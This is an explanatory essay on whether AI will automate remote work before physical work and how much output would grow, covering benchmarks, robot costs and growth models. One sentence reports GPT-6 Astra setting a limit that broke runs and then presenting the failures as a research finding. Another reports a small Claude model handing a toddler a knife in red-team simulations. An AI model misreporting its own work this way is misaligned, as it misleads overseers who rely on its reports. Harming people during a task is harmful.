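# Automating remote work before physical work: the thesis and its economic consequences

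## Why computer work is expected to be automated first, and what the evidence shows

Economists and forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) often distinguish work that a person can do entirely on a computer, such as writing software, keeping accounts or designing a brochure, from work that needs a body in a particular place, such as plumbing or nursing. Several researchers expect AI to take over most computer work well before physical work. If they are right, computer work will for a time be cheap and almost unlimited while people still have to do the physical work. Much of AI's economic effect will then depend on how much the extra computer work is worth without more physical work to go with it.

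Remote work here means work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, whether or not anyone does it that way now. The work of an accountant who commutes to an office every day still counts if it could all be done from home. Most jobs combine tasks that can be done remotely with tasks that can't, and automation usually takes over individual tasks before whole jobs. Researchers therefore tend to count tasks rather than jobs. For the United States, they usually take the tasks from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and what each involves.

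The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in production. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between remote and physical work is 0.5 and remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms use only about 0.5% more of it relative to physical work. Its share of spending falls, and scarce physical work holds output back. At an elasticity of 2, firms use about 2% more, so the share rises and abundant remote work can largely replace physical work. The threshold between the two cases is an elasticity of 1, where the share stays constant. Matthew Barnett, one of the main writers on the subject, gives a historical example of each case. Farming shrank as a share of the economy when it mechanised, because people want only so much food however cheap it gets, while British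 textiles grew when they mechanised.

Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and their economic consequences. In April 2025 Barnett and two others from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments. In these environments, an AI model practises a job's tasks and receives a score that its developers can use for training. The company's stated aim is full automation, meaning that machines can do every task employers now pay people to do, including physical tasks. It is starting with white-collar work. Its business therefore depends on the thesis, because training environments for office work are worth buying only if AI can learn that work reasonably soon. This interest is a reason for caution about the founders' forecasts, although Erdil set out the reasoning for expecting remote work to be automated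 first some months before the company launched.

### Reasons for expecting this order

Computer work is expected to be automated first partly because it leaves records. Language models were trained on text, code and images from the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on hand movements. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explained that engineers teach a robot a new task by having someone operate it remotely through the task hundreds of times, then training a model on the recordings. Software is also cheap to copy. A developer whose model can prepare a tax return can run a million copies for the price of the computing, whereas a second towel-folding robot needs its own motors, grippers and maintenance.

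Robots have also tended to arrive later than predicted. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would appear. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020.

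A more theoretical argument starts from Moravec's paradox, which is that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, are hard for machines, while tasks people find hard are often easy for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers at an adult level but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had ample time to refine seeing and moving, which are very old skills, while abstract thought evolved recently.

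Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a quantitative version of this explanation. The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, and a person lives about 10^9 seconds by age 30, so a lifetime's learning takes roughly 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use more computation than that, and far more data. Erdil reasons that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks people still do better. These cannot be knowledge stored in the genes, because the genome holds only about 400 megabytes, compared with perhaps 100 terabytes in the brain's connections. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's architecture, basic instincts and way of learning. Because evolution is slow, the brain's advantage should be largest in skills that are both old and valuable for survival. Perception and movement meet both conditions,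 but language and general reasoning are too new.

Erdil draws a rough test from this. People differ little at skills that evolution has optimised heavily, so a skill at which they differ greatly after equal training should be automated early. By this test, mathematical research, software engineering, novel writing, digital art and the remote parts of senior management should be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. This division does not quite match the one between remote and in-person work, since teachers and pharmacists generally work in person but need little dexterity. Erdil calls these ideas speculative and gives no dates.

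In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox, pointing out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers ignore these because they are uninteresting. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they fit the paradox whether or not tasks in general do. Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning, using ideas mostly from the 1980s, suddenly improved it in 2012 and 2013.

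This criticism seems right about the general law, and it is a good reason not to assume that progress in robotics will be slow. But the thesis depends only on the narrower claim that machines will master computer work before physical work, and there is now direct evidence about both kinds of work.

### How much remote work AI can do

The most useful measure of AI's ability to do remote work is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

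When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent reached 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. By July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the gain came from a better set-up, which gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. The July scores predate models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may well understate what the best systems could do by the end of 2026.

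AI performance is still low. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but it had crudely rounded prongs that a jeweller would not accept.

On the Remote Labor Index, AI models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer. This complicates forecasts that track AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. That common measure assumes longer tasks are harder. The Center for AI Safety attributes the result to the mixture of skills involved. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a trained musician but beyond current models, while a model may take minutes to finish a coding job or a piece of digital art that would take a person hours. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, by contrast, found that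 in people's actual use of Claude, success falls as the human time for a task rises. The two results are compatible if length matters mainly among tasks of a similar type, and type matters more across a varied set of commissions. In that case, extending a single trend in task length would not predict when remote work will be automated, because some kinds would be automated early and others later, regardless of how long they take.

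The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned to match human ratings of earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the scores of the newest ones by a factor of two to three. To assess a 3D project properly, a judge has to open the files in the right software and inspect them, and current agents are weak at using such software. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the accompanying 3D model was malformed. High scores on computer-work benchmarks that rely on automated grading therefore deserve some suspicion.

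Freelance commissions are also more clearly defined than most employment, since clients have already decided what they want and gathered the files. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI similarly argued in February 2026 that the tasks in benchmarks of economic value in general are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Epoch AI has therefore tested models on its own staff's work. Early in 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several personal work tasks to AI, which failed all of them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to the institute's website by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

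A larger test followed in the autumn. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and every output would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models under study.

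*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

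The tasks come from one small research organisation, whose own staff did the grading, and they probably require more judgement than most office work. The test also loses its easiest tasks over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The averages therefore cover only the work left after some automation.

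Mollick (2026) gave a more favorable assessment in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judging Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick added that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many.

### What robots can do, and at what price

Physical work has a different problem, in that robots can do most of its tasks but usually only in limited settings. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026) analyzed some 19,000 job tasks, counting as a robot any autonomous machine that senses and acts physically. It found that robots can today perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, or 34% of all working hours. Driving and warehouse jobs scored high, while nursing and general repair scored low. The analysis separated robots that need a purpose-built space, such as an assembly line, from those that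 can manage a reasonably orderly warehouse or an unpredictable public road.

Robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks, far fewer than they can physically do. Anthropic estimates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, uses welding to explain the gap. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the joint. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing the person.

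*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI from earlier in the year, suggests that three-quarters is a generous figure for practical ability as well. It assesses robots on 14 concrete tasks for reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining. The table gives a selection.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
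|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Robots from Amazon and Boston Dynamics work in real warehouses with over 99% reliability |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Wheeled robots and drones serve paying customers in small zones |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | One company reports 95% success on T-shirts and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
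| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Robots can plug into exposed ports; none has attempted the full job |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |

Robots have progressed further at moving around than at handling objects, which takes more precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a lesser obstacle because a machine can work 20 hours a day. The main obstacle is transferring what a robot has learned to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place. A factory owner can arrange the building around such a robot, but a robot plumber would have to work in customers' kitchens as they are.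 Anthropic counts a task as within reach even if a robot can do it only in a controlled setting, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two assessments.

The evidence gives qualified support to the expectation that computer work will be automated before physical work. AI still falls short of professional quality on most remote projects, but the share it can complete rose about sixfold in nine months. Robots can already do a good deal of physical work in favourable conditions, and people keep those jobs for now largely because robots are expensive and work settings vary.

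### Whether an AI that can do remote work could also run robots

Some researchers agree that remote work will be automated first but doubt that physical work would lag far behind. They argue that an AI able to do essentially all remote work, which is far beyond the systems tested above, would have to be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and learning on the job. People already drive vehicles, fly drones and perform surgery remotely, and they can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. An AI with the same abilities should be able to learn to control machines this quickly too. A large model would be too slow to control fast, fine movements itself, but it could supervise a smaller, faster model.

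A count of the tasks involved in physical production shows that heavy industry depends less on manual work than the phrase "physical work" suggests. The count covers the industries an economy would need to build more robots, chips, power plants and factories, and leaves out restaurants, hospitals and most other services. It uses US input-output tables to identify those industries and O*NET to identify what their workers do. More than half of the tasks would either disappear or could be done by a remote worker, as with data collection, paperwork and coordination. Operating vehicles and cranes accounts for another 6%, and reading instruments or inspecting things for 8%. About 33% require movement and manual dexterity, and half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit the machine. The count is of little use for judging care work or home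 repair, and it relies on broad categories of task rather than a trial of each one.

Recent experiments give the argument some support. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, has beaten the best specialised robot models at manipulation. These specialised models, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had general models supervise one of them. Supervision still reduced performance somewhat on tasks the specialised model could do alone, but the strongest general models now improve performance somewhat on tasks it could not. However, skill at computer work does not fully carry over to physical tasks. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues let Claude models control a simulated household robot, the models often misread their surroundings, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5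 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experimenters had chosen situations likely to expose failures, so the rate does not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Better software alone may not make robots dexterous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that the skin of the hand has some 17,000 receptors that current methods do not even try to reproduce. No robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity. But people with two-pronged hook prostheses and almost no sense of touch can farm and weld. Holson had also expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but told Scientific American that robots learned both from video alone. Touch probably matters most for work done out of sight, such as fastening a connector behind a panel, and for limp materials such as cable. Wire harnesses, the bundles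 of cable inside cars and appliances, are still overwhelmingly made by hand. These look like isolated tasks that will stay hard to automate, and they are more common in repair than in factory production.

The more serious reply is that a capable AI would still need robot bodies, which are expensive today. But the 40-year figure assumes that past price trends continue, and there is not much reason to think they would. According to 최, the assumed decline is about 3% a year, which compounds to a fall of roughly 70% over 40 years. At 10% a year, robots would reach the same price in under 12 years, and at 20% in five or six. Past prices are for robots that could do little without being programmed for each site, which often costs more than the arm itself. An AI that could work out the job unaided would remove much of that expense, and the resulting demand would justify mass production.

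Prices of some machines may already be falling faster. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports a Shenzhen manufacturer's claim that it has cut the price of a humanoid robot capable of practical tasks to below that amount, about $14,000. A manufacturer's claim about its own product is weak evidence, and a low price is of little use if the robot cannot do the job. Rivière and Denain describe a $13,500 humanoid that poured water on leaves and floor when set to water plants. Small price cuts would also have little effect, since 최 reports that robots 20% cheaper would compete for only 0.8% of working hours. Prices would have to fall a lot, and manufacturers would then need several years to build enough machines. On this evidence, a lag of some years between fully automating remote work and automating physical work is easier to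 defend than a lag of four decades.

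## How much output would grow if remote work were automated

The best-known estimate of how much output would grow if AI automated remote work but not physical work comes from Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI. Barnett concludes that US output could double under pessimistic assumptions and grow more than tenfold under assumptions he thinks are more likely. Both estimates are for an AI that can do all remote work, which is well beyond the systems of 2026. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, and the evidence for its value is weak.

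### How much work is remote

Barnett first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person based on its description, then checked a small random selection by hand. GPT-4o labelled 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

Barnett's 13% looks hard to reconcile with a much-cited earlier estimate that is nearly three times as high. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs earn 46% of all wages.

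The difference in method explains much of the gap. Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations using two O*NET surveys of working conditions and activities, as they describe in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. They ruled out an occupation if the answers showed an obstacle, such as working outdoors every day or hardly ever using email. They counted every other occupation as possible at home, including most teaching, as the Economics Observatory points out. Classifying individual tasks is stricter, because supervising a classroom is clearly an in-person task even if survey questions about email and outdoor work wouldn't show that.

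Barnett adds that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards. In 2020, people accepted lessons by video and doctor's appointments by phone because the alternative was nothing. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that Dingel and Neiman regard their 37% estimate as an upper bound, and that just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic.

Barnett uses the 34% figure to calculate output, and so treats every task as worth the same. Jobs that people can do from home pay better than average, so remote work's share of pay may well be higher than its share of tasks. The 46% figure is probably too high, because it counts all of a teacher's pay as pay for remote work.

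### From a share of tasks to a change in output

To get from the share to a change in output, Barnett uses a standard formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A[aR^p + (1 − a)N^p]^(1/p)

Y is the economy's output. R is the amount of remote labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, and N is the amount of physical labour. A is general productivity, which multiplies everything. If R and N are both scaled to 1 at the start, a is the share of income that initially goes to remote work, here 0.34. The parameter p sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − p). An elasticity of 0.5 means p = −1, and one of 10 means p = 0.9.

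Barnett models automation as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in R. For the United States, this would mean tens of billions of digital workers. Barnett estimates that ten billion of them working around the clock would need about 250 million H100s (the Nvidia chip then standard for AI), a number that chip production might allow in the early 2030s.

These figures are calculated from Barnett's formula, with A = 1, physical labour fixed and a thousandfold increase in remote labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, output becomes 1/(0.34/1,000 + 0.66), or about 1.5 times its starting level. This is almost the maximum of 1/0.66 that output could reach with unlimited remote labour. A hundredfold increase would already bring output within 1% of that maximum, so the remaining increase adds very little. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to R^0.34 × N^0.66, and output rises 10.5 times. At an elasticity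 of 10, it rises about 300 times.

Barnett assumes that half of the people whose remote jobs disappear would take up physical work. Physical workers would then go from 66% of the original workforce to 83%, so N would rise from 1 to about 1.26. This raises the gain from 1.5 times to about 1.9 times at an elasticity of 0.5, close to the doubling in Barnett's pessimistic case, but makes almost no difference at an elasticity of 10.

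A doubling of output over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means about 26%, compared with the usual US rate of 2 or 3%. Barnett uses ten years as an illustration, but the formula doesn't specify how long the rise would take. It gives a one-time rise in output that doesn't make the economy grow faster afterwards, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier review of the arguments, calls a level effect.

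### Where the elasticity comes from

Barnett's first source is the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, while output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because some people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output would have fallen far more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9. Barnett says to take this estimate with "a huge grain of salt" because the model is fragile and covers only one country.

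There are good reasons to set the number aside altogether. Dan Carey pointed out in a March 2025 reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move. Their success is weak evidence about the tasks that didn't move. The fit also doesn't account for the government's record stimulus spending, which was supporting output.

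An even more basic problem is that the pandemic mostly changed where people worked. An accountant who moved from an office to a kitchen table in April 2020 did the same tasks as before, and those tasks were already remote by the definition that matters for automation. In data on working from home, however, the move appears as physical labour turning into remote labour with hardly any loss of output, which makes the two kinds of labour look almost interchangeable. Learning whether extra accounting can make up for a shortage of nursing would require a case in which the mix of tasks changed.

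Barnett acknowledges that output may have held up because much more work is remote than the 34% suggests, but replies that the economic effect would be very large either way, since AI could then take over more of the economy. This holds for a doubling of output but not for a tenfold rise, which would require remote work to make up about 90% of the economy, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed physical labour. Barnett also concedes that official statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

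The second source is research on skilled and unskilled workers, which Barnett uses as a stand-in because graduate jobs are more often remote. Barnett cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 682 estimates. Most lie between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggests a true value nearer 4. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024) likewise gives a mean of 4, with a lower bound of 2.

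Three years earlier the same team had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same literature. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), a draft based on 729 estimates, put the US elasticity at 0.6 to 0.9. The reversal has to do with how economists measure the elasticity. Most studies estimate its inverse, from how far graduates' relative wages fall when there are more graduates. In the draft, Havranek and colleagues argued that researchers tend not to report low or insignificant elasticities, so the published average is too high. In the final paper they concluded that selective reporting mainly inflates the inverse, so the published average elasticity is too low. Measurement error has the opposite effect, but they found it to be smaller.

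The published version deserves more weight than the draft, but a correction that can move the estimate from below 1 to 4 isn't a secure basis for a forecast. Skilled and unskilled labour also correspond only loosely to remote and physical work. Surgeons and electricians are skilled and work with their hands, while many call-centre workers have no degree. Skilled and unskilled workers can also do each other's jobs to some extent, which is part of what these studies measure, but a language model can't switch to waiting tables as a graduate can.

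The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour may be a closer comparison, because remote labour supplied by data centres is in effect capital. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US.

Barnett bases his pessimistic case on a third source, the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods. Economists commonly set it at around 0.5, even though people can't live without food and other goods are a poor substitute for it, and Barnett takes this value as a lower bound. Carey traces the number to a study of inflation policy in developing countries, whose range of 0.34 to 0.6 seems to rest more on intuition than measurement. Studies of how industries substitute between the supplies they buy often find values much closer to zero. There is also no obvious reason why remote and physical work should be easier to substitute for each other than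 food and clothing.

The table applies Barnett's formula to each of these values, again with remote labour multiplied by 1,000 and a starting share of 34%.

| Basis for the elasticity | Elasticity | Output if physical labour is fixed | Output if half the displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | 0.45 to 0.87 | 1.4 to 5.2 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times |
| Food and other goods | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
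| Skilled and unskilled labour, 2021 draft | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.9 to 6.1 times | 2.3 to 7.3 times |
| Threshold value | 1 | 10.5 times | 12.2 times |
| Skilled and unskilled labour, 2024 paper | 2 to 4 | 130 to 240 times | 130 to 240 times |
| Barnett's optimistic case | 10 | 300 times | 300 times |

The share of remote work matters much less than the elasticity. Raising the share from 34% to 46% increases the output multiple from 1.5 to about 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 10.5 to 24 at an elasticity of 1.

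### How a flexible economy can stall

The results in the bottom rows are suspect. At an elasticity of 10, the formula gives almost the same 300-fold increase even if physical labour falls to zero. This implies that an economy with no farmhands, builders or nurses could produce about 300 times as much as today's. At any elasticity above 1, neither input is essential in the formula, so it allows production without physical labour. This doesn't matter when economists study small changes, in which physical labour never comes close to running out, but Barnett applies the formula to a thousandfold change.

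Carey's main objection is that an elasticity measured today may not hold over such a large change. He illustrates this with an economy made up of accounting firms and bricklaying firms. For each dollar of output, accounting firms need 75 cents' worth of remote labour and 25 cents' worth of physical labour, while bricklaying firms need the reverse. Neither can change these proportions much (the elasticity within each firm is 0.01), but customers switch very readily between the two products (an elasticity of 44). Accounting starts out as 34% of the economy.

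The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the elasticity within firms and the elasticity between products. The weight on the elasticity between products depends on how much switching between products is possible. It starts at about 23%, and the elasticity between products is 44, so switching between products contributes about 10 to the average. Anyone who measured the economy's elasticity at the start would find it as high as in Barnett's optimistic case.

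As remote labour becomes abundant, accounting becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying, so customers switch to it and physical workers move from bricklaying firms to accounting firms. Output grows fast while this lasts. Across both kinds of firm, physical labour accounted for 58 cents of each dollar of the original output, and each dollar of accounting still needs 25 cents' worth. Once every physical worker is in accounting, they can therefore support 58/25, or about 2.3, times the original output. At that point no bricklaying is left to switch away from, and the economy's elasticity has fallen from 10 to nearly 0.01. By the same arithmetic, output reaches this ceiling when remote labour has grown only about fourfold, so the rest of the thousandfold increase adds almost nothing.

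These proportions put remote work's initial share of income at 42% instead of Barnett's 34%, but the mechanism works at either share. How far output can rise depends mainly on how little physical labour the most computerised firms need. In another version of the example, accounting firms need only about one cent's worth of physical labour per dollar, and output rises about fiftyfold before levelling off.

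Carey's example proves that a stall is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is. Real customers would not give up a house for more tax returns as willingly as the customers in the example do. But making the customers more realistic would not support the optimistic case, because the economy would then have a lower elasticity from the start. A well-known calibration by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi sets the elasticity at 0.9 between the products of different industries, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital, taken together, and the supplies it buys, and 0.001 between those supplies. If those values are even roughly right, physical work would become a bottleneck early on.

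In response to some of Carey's points, Barnett corrected a mistake in the starting values behind the essay's graphs and revised the essay to allow for displaced workers who move to physical jobs. Neither change addresses the objection that the elasticity may fall.

### How large a gain the evidence supports

A smaller version of Barnett's claim holds up well. Even if remote and physical work can't replace each other at all (an elasticity of zero), output would rise by about 26% if half the displaced remote workers moved to physical jobs, because more people would be doing the scarce work. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise to 1.9 times its original level, which over ten years is growth of more than 6% a year.

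Both figures assume that people who move from remote to physical work, such as accountants who take construction jobs, are as productive as the workers already there. This is optimistic for the first few years. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's larger model of automation, makes the stronger assumption that all displaced workers move immediately and without cost. It notes that this may overstate the pace of AI's economic impact.

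Barnett considers it "highly likely" that US output would more than double and thinks it would probably grow tenfold. The claim about doubling is reasonable if the elasticity is somewhat above 0.5 or if most displaced workers find physical jobs. Tenfold growth would require the elasticity to stay at about 1 or higher throughout the increase in remote labour, and none of Barnett's three sources establishes that it would.

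Mainstream growth economists usually assume an elasticity below 1 between tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links", and in their model automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with a future in which growth does not accelerate. They calibrate the model to the historical record of automation and don't assume that AI takes over all remote work, so their figures don't directly contradict Barnett's. But the figures do show how much a few slow tasks can limit output when machines do most of the others.

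Automating more tasks would loosen this restraint considerably. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine labour and all displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating 34% of tasks multiplies output by 2.3, automating 70% multiplies it by 11, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100. This helps explain why *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which considers automation in general, concludes that only elasticities below about a third would block massive increases in output.

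Coey suggests in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that innovation would turn towards the bottleneck tasks, and that AI might make the people who do them more productive as well as replacing people elsewhere. For example, an electrician who gets an instant diagnosis from AI through a phone camera can finish more jobs in a day. In Barnett's formula, with abundant remote labour and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises almost exactly in proportion to effective physical labour. A tenfold rise in output would then require between six and seven times as much of that labour, which could come from more productive workers, more workers or robots.

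The effect on output depends heavily on how long physical work takes to automate after cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an illustrative calculation in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. This 80-year gap follows from assuming that computing power grows by about 20% a year and that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would be about 23 years. If the lag were only some years, as the evidence on robots suggests, physical work would hold output back only briefly.

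Barnett regards the formula as conservative in one respect because it holds general productivity, A, constant. Historically, larger economies have produced more inventions, and billions of digital workers could include many researchers. Faster research would raise A and might also produce better robots. But many experiments need laboratories, equipment and people to run them, so the shortage of physical work that limits the rest of the economy could also limit research.

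## The GATE model of automation and growth

Barnett's formula starts from a thousandfold increase in remote labour without specifying where the investment comes from or how long the increase takes. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model, released in March 2025, is an attempt to fill both gaps. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. In the default run, gross world product (the total output of the world's economies) grows by 23% in 2027.

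### From investment to computing power

The loop runs on effective compute, the amount of computation available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation a task needs, the same chips count for twice as much. In *GATE*, effective compute (C) changes each year by:

gC − 0.3C + I × H × S

S is the efficiency of AI software and g is its growth rate. H is the computation that a dollar of new hardware buys, and I is investment in hardware. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, but better chip designs improve only newly bought hardware.

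Research spending raises hardware efficiency (H) and software efficiency (S), but with diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling the hardware research budget speeds up hardware progress by only about 10%. Each doubling of efficiency also slows further progress, by about 5% for hardware and 20% for software.

Expanding hardware quickly costs extra because chip factories take around two years to build. Under the model's formula for these adjustment costs, buying as much hardware in one year as the world already has would cost ten times as much as buying it gradually. Doing the same with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, would cost one and a half times as much as buying it gradually.

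### From computing power to automated tasks

GATE orders all tasks from least to most complex, and AI automates them in that order. Economic incentives can change how soon AI automates a task, but not the order.

The share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train the largest model. It starts at 10%. By default, it begins to rise at about 10^30.5 operations and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in that range adds roughly 15 percentage points. A model can also handle harder tasks by using more computation while it works, for instance to try many solutions and pick the best. At most, this has the same effect as about 300 times more training compute. The largest training run therefore has to reach about 10^28 operations before the share starts to rise, compared with 5 × 10^25 at the start of the simulation.

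AI also needs computation to do the work after it is trained. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computing power assigned to it by the computation needed to match one person. That requirement ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest, based on an estimate for the human brain. If a task calls for ten times more training than the largest model has had, running the AI takes 100 times more computation.

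With these numbers, the easier tasks take very little computing power. All the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10^28 operations a year, could support some 20 billion digital workers on a task 30% of the way from the easiest to the hardest, if a model had enough training to do it. The same computing power could support only 10,000 on the hardest task.

### From automated tasks to output

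Output (Y) depends on work and capital:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, and A is general productivity, which stays constant. W combines the work done on every task, using the same kind of formula as Barnett's but with a continuous range of tasks in place of two kinds of labour:

W = (average of w^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

For each task, w is the number of people plus digital workers doing it. The default ρ of −0.65 means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit output, even though displaced workers move to them immediately.

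An imaginary planner makes all the decisions in the GATE model. Each year it divides world output among consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. It also divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner knows in advance how automation will unfold and aims for the best possible consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year. Since nothing is bought or sold, the model has no prices, wages or interest rates.

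### What GATE can say about remote work

GATE doesn't distinguish remote from physical tasks, and it doesn't include robots. In the model, AI may need more computation to do a plumber's job than to prepare a tax return, but it doesn't need robotic arms or a van. When Epoch AI launched GATE, it acknowledged that AI would in practice need equipment such as robots to replace people at every task. The technical paper cites a lack of good data on robotics as one reason for omitting the distinction.

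The model therefore can't simulate a period in which AI has automated computer work but not physical work. Its share of automated tasks always climbs to 100% once there is enough computing power. Its production formula can still give the gain if the share stops at Barnett's 34%. With unlimited digital workers and the default values, output would rise to about 1.5 times its original level if displaced workers stayed idle, and to about 2 times if they all moved to physical tasks. Once capital had grown in line with output, the figures would be 1.9 and 2.9 times. These figures are close to Barnett's pessimistic case, and automation would add nothing more until robots arrived.

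### The default results

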